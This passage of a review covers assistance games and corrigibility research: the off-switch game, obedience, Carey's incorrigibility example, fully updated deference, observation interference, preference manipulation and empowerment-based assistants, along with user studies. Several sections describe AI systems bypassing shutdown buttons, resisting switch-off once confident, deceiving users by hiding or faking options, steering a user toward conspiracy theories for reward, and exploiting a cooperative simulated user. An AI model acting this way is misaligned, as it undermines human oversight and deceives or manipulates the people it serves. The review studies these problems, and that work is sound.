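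Suppose an action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 on average. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. According to Theorem 1, waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and it is strictly better if the assistant thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even an assistant that is 99 per cent sure the action is good should wait, since waiting is worth 1.98 and acting is worth 1.96.

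Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability ε. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 2(1 − ε) − 0.4 × 2ε = 1.2 − 2ε

which beats acting only while ε is below 0.4. That is also the probability that the assistant would be wrong to act. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, an assistant that is inclined to act should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. At 99 per cent confidence, the human's error rate has to be below 1 per cent. An assistant that is completely certain should not wait for anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

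If the human is Boltzmann-rational instead, and the assistant's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

The slope is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises. A correction is a decision that overrules the assistant's best guess. If lightning were to hit the switch at random, the slope would be zero and only the loss would remain, so the assistant would have no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning. (Wängberg and colleagues later solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017).)

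Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the reward was highest when the assistant's uncertainty matched its evidence. Making the assistant as unsure as possible, which the formula might tempt a designer to do, made it less useful. Exaggerated uncertainty lowered the reward more when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

The assistant's incentive to defer also depends on how much of the human's time deferring takes. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, shows that this incentive can disappear with small changes to three assumptions: that the game is played once, that the human is rational, and that giving feedback doesn't reduce the reward. In the example, a faultless human's decision adds 0.8 to the reward, so the assistant should act without asking if the time the human spends deciding is worth more than 0.8.

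### What an assistant gains by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) covers orders of every kind. In each round, the human orders an action, and the assistant either carries it out or does something else. The assistant's *obedience* is the probability that it follows the order. Its *autonomy advantage* is the expected reward from the action it takes minus the expected reward from the action the human ordered.

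An assistant that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience. In a version where each round is independent and the reward is linear in θ, Milli and colleagues prove that the best assistant never has a negative advantage if its model of the human is correct. It follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns θ, it comes to follow only optimal orders, so if someone gives the best order 70 per cent of the time, it will eventually obey them 70 per cent of the time. People who make more mistakes gain more in the end, but the assistant takes longer to learn what they want.

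All this reverses if the assistant's reward model leaves something out. For example, a passenger might order a car to take the coast road for the view. The car's model includes only time and tolls, and it rules out any preference for delay. The coast road is slower and costs more, so no preference the car can represent would explain the order. The car treats the order as a mistake and takes the motorway, however often the passenger repeats it. In simulations with ten features, Milli and colleagues found that missing features could make the autonomy advantage negative, meaning a blindly obedient assistant would have done better. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the assistant more obedient than necessary, but it still reached the full advantage in the end.

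Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for an assistant to detect that its model is missing features. One simple way to estimate θ is to choose the value that makes the orders so far most probable. An assistant that does this will follow a person's first order as long as some value of θ would make that order the best one. The researchers had the assistant obey ten orders and check, for each, whether it would have followed that order had it come first. If it would have refused too many, it concluded that its model was wrong and kept obeying. When features were missing, this assistant earned more reward than one without the check. When the features were right, it eventually did as well as the other.

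### A sign error

The check can't catch every fault. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an assistant that confuses two actions, one good and one bad. Each time the human orders the good action, the assistant's prediction matches the order as the assistant understands it, so its model looks perfect. When the assistant later starts acting on its own, it takes the bad action every time.

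Carey's main example is a programming error. The assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, which makes the assistant value the risky action at 2 or 54. A faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The human loses 50 in the 5 per cent of cases where the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the total is negative.

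Carey then lets the human order a shutdown after the assistant has chosen the risky action but before the damage, but this doesn't help. The faulty assistant is uncertain about θ, as the off-switch argument requires, and it treats the order as evidence. However, that evidence can only shift its belief between two values for the action, 2 and 54, and both are better than the 0 it would get for stopping. The earlier theorems don't apply because they assume that the assistant reaches the correct belief about the reward.

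If the shutdown order works automatically, the human can ask for the safe action and press the button if the assistant does anything else. A working assistant then earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. However, a faulty assistant will bypass the button if it can find a way. Rewarding assistants heavily for shutting down makes the working ones shut down too, so the human gets no help. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that the assistant has no incentive to remove. He thinks such a system is feasible within CIRL, but doesn't provide one.

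### When the assistant has learned enough

An assistant may also become less deferential without any typing error. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the assistant's only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a third condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and informative human interventions.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes what happens without this condition. The assistant could disable its switch, study the person until it knows what they want, and then decide for itself. In the example with +2 and −2, it would expect a value of 1.2 from this plan if it could study the person without any loss or error, compared with 1.0 from waiting for a person who errs 10 per cent of the time. Once the assistant has learned all it can, it has no reason to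 defer. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist being switched off even while it is still uncertain.

If the assistant's conclusions are right, the person is better off and has little reason to object. But the assistant can learn as much as possible and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Once people tell it their favourite colour is red, it has no further use for them.

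Stuart Russell replies in the same article that the machine could become certain of something so wrong only if its prior gave every other possibility a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would stay uncertain and act cautiously. Even if the prior excluded the exact truth, a close substitute might give people 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answers that the machine will stop deferring long before it is certain, as soon as it expects that further evidence won't be worth collecting. It will then maximize the average of the remaining possibilities, and Yudkowsky expects that average to be far from what people want under any learning rule they currently know how to write down.

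Russell is right that deference should fade when a belief is well founded, since people shouldn't have to keep confirming how they take their coffee. But a broad prior isn't enough to make a belief well founded. The assistant's model of human behaviour also has to be accurate enough for the evidence to lead to the right conclusion, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observing people can't establish that on its own.

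When an assistant acts without waiting for the human's decision, the human can lose far more if the assistant's confidence is misplaced than they gain if it is justified. Suppose the assistant is 99 per cent sure that an action is worth +2 rather than −2, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. The assistant calculates that acting is worth 1.96 and waiting is worth 1.88, so it acts. If its confidence is justified, the human gains 0.08 on average. But if the evidence supports a probability of only 0.6, acting is worth 0.4 and waiting 1.1, so the human loses 0.7 on average. A designer who thought these were the only two possibilities would need to be about 90 per cent sure that the assistant's confidence was justified before letting it act on its own.

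### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and has version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant has code for this that works on only one of the versions. The person knows which version they have, the assistant knows which version the code works on, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives both of them the following reward, and not running it gives 0.

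| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person can't tell which code it has. With version 1.0 they should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average. With version 2.0 they should agree, because it is worth +2. The expected reward is 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The person gives the same answers as before, and the expected reward rises to

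(3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75

This is the only optimal joint policy. The human is perfectly rational and the assistant has exactly the same goal, but it still bypasses the human half the time because it can't tell them what it knows. If the two could share all their information, they would run the code only when it worked, for an expected reward of 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that a player who knows everything relevant that the other knows can safely make every decision. When neither player does, the best assistant can defer less as the human learns more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, an assistant paired with someone who sees only the first digit of the version number should always ask. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant should run one kind of code without asking, and the expected reward rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send more messages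 can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

Private information can also make deference harmful. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) identifies situations where the assistant knows that an action is harmful, but a short-sighted human trusts their initial belief and decides not to check. Deferring to the human helps little here because they don't know there is anything to decide. An assistant that overrides dangerous orders can also fail. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) describes "safety traps", in which the assistant keeps preventing harm but the person never gets what they wanted.

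### Hiding things from the person you are helping

An assistant that can't speak may have to communicate by changing what the person sees. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, someone asks a computer which of ten versions of a program they can install. Only some of the available versions work with their other software, and only the assistant knows which ones. Its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list, so that the person can pick any version that is left.

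Emmons and colleagues call this *observation interference*, because the assistant could have had the same effect on the world while showing the person more. Whether it leaves the person less informed depends on what they know about the assistant. Someone who knows its policy learns more from the short list than from the full one, because every version on it will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal joint policy in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't withhold information in this sense. If the assistant has no private information, it never needs to hide anything.

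These results assume that the human plays their part of an optimal pair. Real people may not, and then the assistant can have reasons to interfere that are harder to defend. In one example, a person chooses between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processing and only a little about the brand of its main processor. Neither machine is built for graphics, so if both were described accurately, the person's choice would reveal only their taste in brands. The assistant therefore deceives the person by making one look like a graphics machine, then uses their choice to schedule later jobs in a way that serves them better. If the two could exchange messages freely, the assistant could just ask, though Emmons and colleagues note that messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

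The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β at 1 gets an expected reward of 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. With the manual, they choose wrongly 27 per cent of the time when the better setting is worth only 1. With the summary, they always expect a difference of 4, the average of 1 and 7, and choose wrongly less than 2 per cent of the time. The gain is tiny and depends on taking this model of error literally.

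### Is the definition wrong, or the intuition?

An assistant can be helpful even if it runs code without permission or fakes a menu. If the person minds this and the assistant still scores well, the reward function leaves out something they care about, just as a count of steps leaves out the pleasure of baking. Garber and colleagues similarly warn that the payoff in their game may not represent a person's full preferences.

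Adding the missing preference to the file example can change what the assistant should do. Suppose the person dislikes it when the assistant runs code without asking, with a penalty of c each time. If c is above 1, the assistant should instead throw away legacy code and ask only about modern code, a policy with a value of 1.25. If the person also wants to be asked before the assistant throws anything away, that adds a second penalty, and if this penalty is above 0.5, the assistant should always ask.

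Most of these results count against the intuition that helping means obeying and disclosing everything. The definition can accommodate people who value being asked or told the truth if the designer adds terms for those preferences to the reward function. The designer can answer almost any objection this way, but the definition doesn't show which terms are missing. An assistant that fakes menus, for example, is following a reward function that omits people's dislike of being deceived.

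In Carey's example, by contrast, the definition correctly classifies the faulty assistant as unhelpful, because the true expected reward is negative. But the assistant calculates with its own copy of the reward function, which contains the error. This is a good reason not to rely solely on the assistant's pursuit of reward to make it stop.

Some researchers therefore make deference a separate requirement. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the assistant several goals in strict order, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh deferring to the human, and proves that this works in a version of the partially observable game. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the requirement to specified circumstances, which could exclude cases like the toddler in the car. Any such rule will sometimes lower the reward. In the file example, always asking earns 1 instead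 of 1.75. Milli and colleagues would accept such a loss for now. They eventually want assistants to decide intelligently when to follow orders, but think assistants should err on the side of obedience until the models improve.

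## Do assistants built on these definitions help real people?

Most results so far are theorems or simulations. Only a few studies have let people use an assistant built on one of these definitions, and the researchers usually assigned the participants' goals or at least narrowed them down.

### Doors, dishes and folders

Fern and colleagues tested their hidden-goal model on 12 graduate students in two computer games. In one, the student crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold, and had to open a door to leave each square. The assistant tried to open the right door before the student did. In the other, the student cooked one of eight dishes by fetching ingredients from two shelves, mixing them and heating them. The assistant could do most of these steps too, but it could not pour ingredients into the bowl, because pouring is irreversible.

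The researchers measured effort by counting the student's actions. For each game, they compared two planning rules, one of which simulated how the rest of the game might go.

| Game | Assistant simulates ahead | Actions needed alone | Student's actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | yes | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doors | no | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Cooking | yes | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
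| Cooking | no | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

In the door game, opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. The student always had to open the first door. The better assistant's saving was a little over halfway between those two figures. In the cooking game, the assistant saved less under the more cautious rule, which was to wait until its belief strongly favoured one dish.

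Fern and colleagues calculated the figures for working alone by assuming perfect play, rather than measuring them. Students playing alone would probably have wasted some moves, so the true savings may be larger.

The assistant began by assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational, then adjusted to each student's habits. It treated the assumption as a certain number of past observations. Suppose the assumption counts as ten observations, and in seven of them the student leaves a square by the north door. If the real student then leaves by the east door ten times in a row, the estimated probability of leaving by the north door drops from 70 to 35 per cent. Some students did take the same path whichever doors the assistant opened.

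The third test used a more practical task, finding a folder on a computer. The assistant recommended three of 226 folders and revised its recommendations after each click. On 810 recorded requests to open or save a file, reaching the folder took an average of 1.23 clicks, compared with 1.37 for an existing prediction tool and 2.6 for the Windows default. This was the only test that used goals people had chosen themselves, but the clicks came from a simulated user who accepted every useful shortcut.

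### Why standard training built nothing

The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The house plans come from houses that people built when asked to make any house they liked, and the researchers held some back for testing.

The researchers first paired a simulated builder with an assistant trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant ended up building almost nothing. They think the reward was too noisy for it to learn from. A sensible guess about a block sometimes loses a point, and the shared score also changes with the builder's blocks, which the assistant controls only indirectly. PPO has to use this score alone to learn both what the house should look like and how to help build it.

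| Assistant | Goal completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of goal built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

One of the adjustments rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. This reduced the noise, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the result is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous. An assistant with this reward might stop the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

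### Predicting the house before building it

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating sequences of moves, which requires knowing what each move leads to and how good the result is. In chess, the rules determine both. In an assistance game, the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on the hidden θ.

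AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both. From the history h of the game so far, the network estimates how likely each type of block is at each location in the finished house, and what the human will do next. The search then tries out an assistant action, draws a human action from the prediction, and estimates the reward as

R̂ = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) p(θ | h′)

where the sum runs over all values of θ, and h′ is the history with the two simulated actions added. This lets the assistant build the parts of the house it can predict while it waits for evidence about the rest.

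During training, the simulation contains the real plan and the human's actions, so it can correct each prediction directly and the network no longer has to work out the plan from a noisy total. Without the network's memory of earlier moves, the assistant contributed nothing. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's lead over PPO did not come from extra computation during play.

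With AssistanceZero, the simulated human took 21 per cent fewer actions and the pair finished more of the house. A correct block earns the same reward whoever places it, so the game does not directly reward saving the human work. The human does less because each correct block the assistant places is one the human no longer has to place.

### Which simulated human makes the best training partner?

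The simulated builder in those tests was a poor model of a person, since it left nearly 30 per cent of the house unfinished. To find a better one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people, with an experienced player helping in half of the games, and compared eight models of human behaviour.

Two of the models were trained only to earn reward, one by PPO with some randomness (which approximates a Boltzmann-rational human) and one by AlphaZero. Three imitated the recordings, one using the games with help, one using the games without it, and one using both. The other three combined imitation with search, searching for moves that earned reward but favouring those a person would be likely to make. The table shows the two reward-trained models and the versions of the others that used all the recordings. A lower prediction error means the model gave a higher probability to what people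 did when building alone.

| Builder | Prediction error | Built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| imitation with search | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-trained builders were much too fast and predicted people badly. Pure imitation predicted people best from one move to the next, but its small errors accumulated over a game. Imitation with search predicted people almost as well and built at a similar pace.

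The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with imitation and search did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-trained builders did worst. Laidlaw and colleagues take this as evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. The result fits the theory of misspecification, but it is weaker evidence about real people than it looks, because six of the eight test partners came from the same 18 recordings, which gave assistants trained on those recordings an advantage.

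The rational model can still be a good choice. Fern and colleagues started from one, and their assistants saved students half the work. Their tasks were easy enough for people to do almost perfectly, and their door-opening assistant could correct its model as it went along.

### Sixteen people and their houses

For the human study, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with imitation and search. In tests with its own simulated human partner, this assistant had reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 179, and the pair had completed slightly more of the house (93 per cent instead of 90).

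Laidlaw and colleagues gave each of sixteen participants a different house to build, shown in the game as a transparent blueprint that only that participant could see. Participants built their house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human player, and with an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning (imitating examples of good help). The order varied between participants because people get faster at building a house they have built before. Participants did not know what kind of assistant they had.

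People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They also rated how helpful each assistant was on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

Participants were impressed by how well AssistanceZero learned from corrections, and said the fine-tuned assistant was no help at all.

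This is good evidence that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated human can help real people. The comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing. The fine-tuned assistant first learned to predict a builder's moves from 10,000 simulated games, but it learned how to help from only nine recorded games. With more recorded games, it might have done much better.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an assistant on human ratings, the method that assistance games are supposed to improve on. They explain that ratings would be hard to collect in this game because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater can't easily say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They add that in language models, fine-tuning alone can often come close to the results of training on ratings. Even if that is true, the study can't show that assistance games produce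 better assistants than ratings do.

### Blocks, actions and what people want

Nobody can observe a live user's true reward, so the researchers in the study gave people a blueprint to complete as their goal. They could then measure exactly how much of it was finished and count how many actions the person needed.

These counts match the reward in the game, but they may not match what the participants cared about. Someone might have decided halfway through that the house would look better with a bigger door, and the assistant would still have earned points for restoring the original one. The students who fetched gold may not have cared about it either, since they did it because a screen told them to. Both studies show that an assistant can infer a fixed goal from behaviour and help people reach it with less effort, but they don't test whether it can help people who choose their own goals, which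 may be vague or change.

The helpfulness ratings could capture some of what the counts leave out. But they measure people's opinion of the assistant, which the definition is meant not to depend on.

### From building games to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose a way to train language models. The user's and assistant's messages are the actions, the conversation so far is the state, and θ is a written description of a task someone might want done. One language model plays the user, perhaps after fine-tuning on real chats. At the end, another language model reads the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task.

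Suppose a user asks for a program, and the assistant writes one that looks right but fails on unusual inputs. A human rater might well approve of it. In the proposed game, the judge could run tests that the user never sees, so the assistant would have a reason to look for the bug even if the user wouldn't notice it. The score covers the whole conversation, so a question that makes one reply less satisfying can still raise the score by improving later replies.

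The proposal requires trusting the judge and the task description instead of the rater. A judge that misses the bug will reward it, as a careless rater would, and an assistant can learn to exploit the judge's biases.

Little published work has tried the proposal, and none of the studies with real users described below presents its method as solving an assistance game. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) wrote that assistance games "have not yet been applied to modern LLM agents". They extended the model to goals that change during a conversation, as when a user asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, then rules out dairy. They tested this with simulated users, and people's only role was to rate some of the results.

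### Training on whole conversations

The proposal had a close relative under another name. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small language model with a simulated user who had a hidden goal, such as a particular article to write. To score a reply, they simulated how the conversation might continue and rated the outcome. The rating combined success at the task with how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. (Engagement is not part of the user's goal, so this reward differs from the one in an assistance game.)

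They then asked 201 people to write a document with this assistant, the original model, or the original model with instructions to ask questions. Compared with the original model, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. Everyone had an assistant, so the study doesn't show how much any of them helped compared with writing alone.

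Training also made the assistant ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o, a larger model. But it also asked for clarification on 28 per cent of the clear ones, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-4o. One participant complained about having to repeat information.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the full proposal in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They took users' intentions from real chats, hid them from the assistant and showed them to the judges. They then trained several copies of a small language model in the same way, changing only the simulated user. In one version, the simulated user was a language model playing the part, and in another it was the same model fine-tuned on what real users wrote.

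In one study, 283 people saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one at every turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 51 per cent of the time against the untrained original, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58 per cent of the time.

As in Minecraft, the assistant's performance depended on the human model it trained with. The assistant trained with the role-player scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-player but 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7 and 82.5. Using a more capable role-player did not significantly improve the results, but using a larger fine-tuned model did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a real user.

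Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing user, and their assistant helped people, so role-playing can sometimes be useful. The two studies used different models, rewards and measures, and only Suh and colleagues isolated the effect of the simulated user.

In a benchmark of real requests, the choice of simulated user mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for maths or coding. This complicates the proposal, because hidden tests make success easiest to judge in coding. When a task has a right answer, the assistant's skill may matter more than its understanding of the user.

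A win rate of 58 per cent is a modest gain, and it measures which replies people preferred. The original model had already learned to follow instructions through conventional methods, so the result shows that this kind of training can add to those methods, not that it can replace them.

### Exploiting a cooperative user

An assistant can also learn to exploit the simulated user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that an assistant in training began repeatedly asking whether the user wanted to add anything else. The simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed another piece of its goal each time. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training. The vague question worked on the first simulated user, but it would be little help to a person who doesn't know which details matter.

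Existing language models tend to ask too few questions. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models received only part of a person's goals in a set of planning problems, and none asked about the rest without prompting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* found that models generally asked fewer questions when they reasoned more before answering.

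The method in that paper applies an assistance game without training, by comparing the value of asking with the value of acting. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, the method relied on corrections and asked less. The researchers call tests with real users an important next step.

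In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested a coding assistant that aims to increase what a person can do instead of inferring their goal. The 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time.

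## Can help be defined without inferring what the human wants?

An assistance game needs a θ to define the assistant's objective, but the coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues tested doesn't use one. Most of the games so far also assume that θ covers everything the person cares about and that the assistant can't change it. Real preferences change, and an assistant that can influence them may earn more reward by changing the person's preferences than by helping the person.

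### Making people easier to please

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues let θ change from step to step, with probabilities that depend on what the assistant does. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so showing him the first earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and showing him each later one earns +100. If doing nothing earns 0, ten steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. An assistant that maximizes the sum of Bob's rewards as he experiences them will therefore convert him whenever the game lasts more than two steps.

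The assistant hasn't misread the converted Bob, who really does want this material. But Bob values each step differently before and after his conversion, so J has no definite value until someone decides which judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding.

| Objective | Whose reward function judges each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person's at that moment | converting Bob pays off |
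| Final | the person's at the end | converting Bob pays off even in a one-step game |
| Initial | the person's at the start | early wishes become permanent |
| Natural shifts | the ones the person would have had without the assistant | the person can't improve on how they would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time | the person's at that moment, but the assistant must not alter how their wishes develop | often only inaction is left |
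| Myopic | the person's now, ignoring all later steps | clickbait |
| Privileged | one that the designer considers correct | the designer may choose badly |
| Unanimous | all those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | often only inaction is left |

An assistant that judges everything by the person's initial wishes gains nothing by making them easier to please. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant should keep him one under this objective, and convert him back if he ever recovers. The assistant can also change people in ways they come to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. The assistant pushes him into poetry because he wants it at the start, and keeps him at it even though he comes to hate it, valuing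 it at −10 per step.

A shorter planning horizon prevents some manipulation, since converting Bob benefits the system only from the third step. But clickbait is rewarded immediately, and a short-sighted system ignores the trust it loses later.

Under the unanimous rule, the assistant may influence a person as long as every version of that person would approve, which could allow some teaching or therapy. Bob's two versions disagree about everything, so the assistant can only do nothing.

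Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. For example, someone might dread their first exercise class and enjoy every later one. The mathematics is the same as in Bob's case, so it can't determine which changes are legitimate, and a designer has to judge that.

### One door or three

One way to avoid choosing among reward functions is to leave them out. *Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and for n actions taken from state s it is

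C(s) = max I(a₁…aₙ ; sₙ | s)

Here sₙ is the state after the n actions, and I is the *mutual information*, which is how much learning the person's actions reduces uncertainty about sₙ. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions.

Suppose someone has to leave a room and only one door is open. They end up in the same place whatever they do, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If three doors are open and lead to different rooms, their choice determines where they go, and their empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If they are instead sent to one of the three rooms at random whichever door they choose, their empowerment is 0 because their choice doesn't affect where they end up.

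The formula contains actions and states but not the reward parameter θ. Unlocking two more doors raises the assistant's score by 1.58 bits whichever room the person wants, so the assistant doesn't need a model of their rewards. It also gains nothing by persuading them to like the room they are in.

### From doors to kitchens

Calculating the maximum is very hard in a large environment. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use *effective empowerment* instead, which depends on how the person actually behaves:

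E = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

The E on the right is an average over the game, and s⁺ is a state a random number of steps in the future. With three open doors, someone who uses each equally often still scores 1.58 bits. Someone who uses one door half the time and the others a quarter each scores 1.5, and someone who always uses the same door scores 0. This brings back some of the earlier problem, because an assistant could raise the score by making a person's habits more varied.

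To estimate the mutual information, Myers and colleagues train neural networks to predict the future with and without the human's latest action as an input. If including the action improves the prediction a lot, the action had a lot of influence. The assistant receives this improvement as its reward.

They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, with a simulated human trained by imitation. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

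| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The earlier method estimates empowerment from how widely the results of random actions vary. The new method did much better, which shows that empowerment can work in a fairly complex game. The comparison with an assistant that infers rewards is less informative, because that assistant was no better than random in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third. A stronger reward-inferring assistant, such as AssistanceZero, might have beaten both empowerment methods.

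Myers and colleagues also prove a link to reward. If the human is Boltzmann-rational and the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √E

where β is the human's reliability and e is about 2.718. The theorem assumes that the human could reach any state, and that people are as likely to want any one state of the world as any other. A flooded kitchen is then as likely to be somebody's goal as a clean one. The method doesn't infer what people want, but this guarantee still rests on an assumption about it.

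### Writing only the obvious part

Ellis and colleagues apply the idea to programming. Code that anyone could predict gives the programmer little influence over the rest of the program, so the assistant should write that part and stop where there is a real choice to make. To build training examples, they take an existing program, cut it off at a random point and keep the longest continuation for which

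−log₂(probability of the continuation) < η

A language model supplies the probability, and η sets how predictable the text must be. With η at 0.32, the continuation needs a probability of at least 0.8. If the next three words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the first two together have a probability of 0.86 and all three have 0.43, so the example ends after two words. No human has to rate anything. (The programs themselves came from another language model.)

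In the study with programmers, η was 4, which lowers the limit to one in sixteen. The baseline was the same model without the training, with each suggestion capped at 20 tokens (short pieces of text).

| | Trained to empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

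Multiplying the first and third rows gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions for the assistant people preferred and 21 for the other. The preferred assistant's suggestions were also shorter, so it probably wrote less of the users' code. Ranking the assistants by steps saved could easily have put the other one first.

The result is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops at the right time. It is weaker evidence that help should be defined as empowerment, since a designer could have chosen the same rule just to avoid annoying people. The tasks were also competition problems, which differ from most everyday programming.

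### Influence over things nobody cares about

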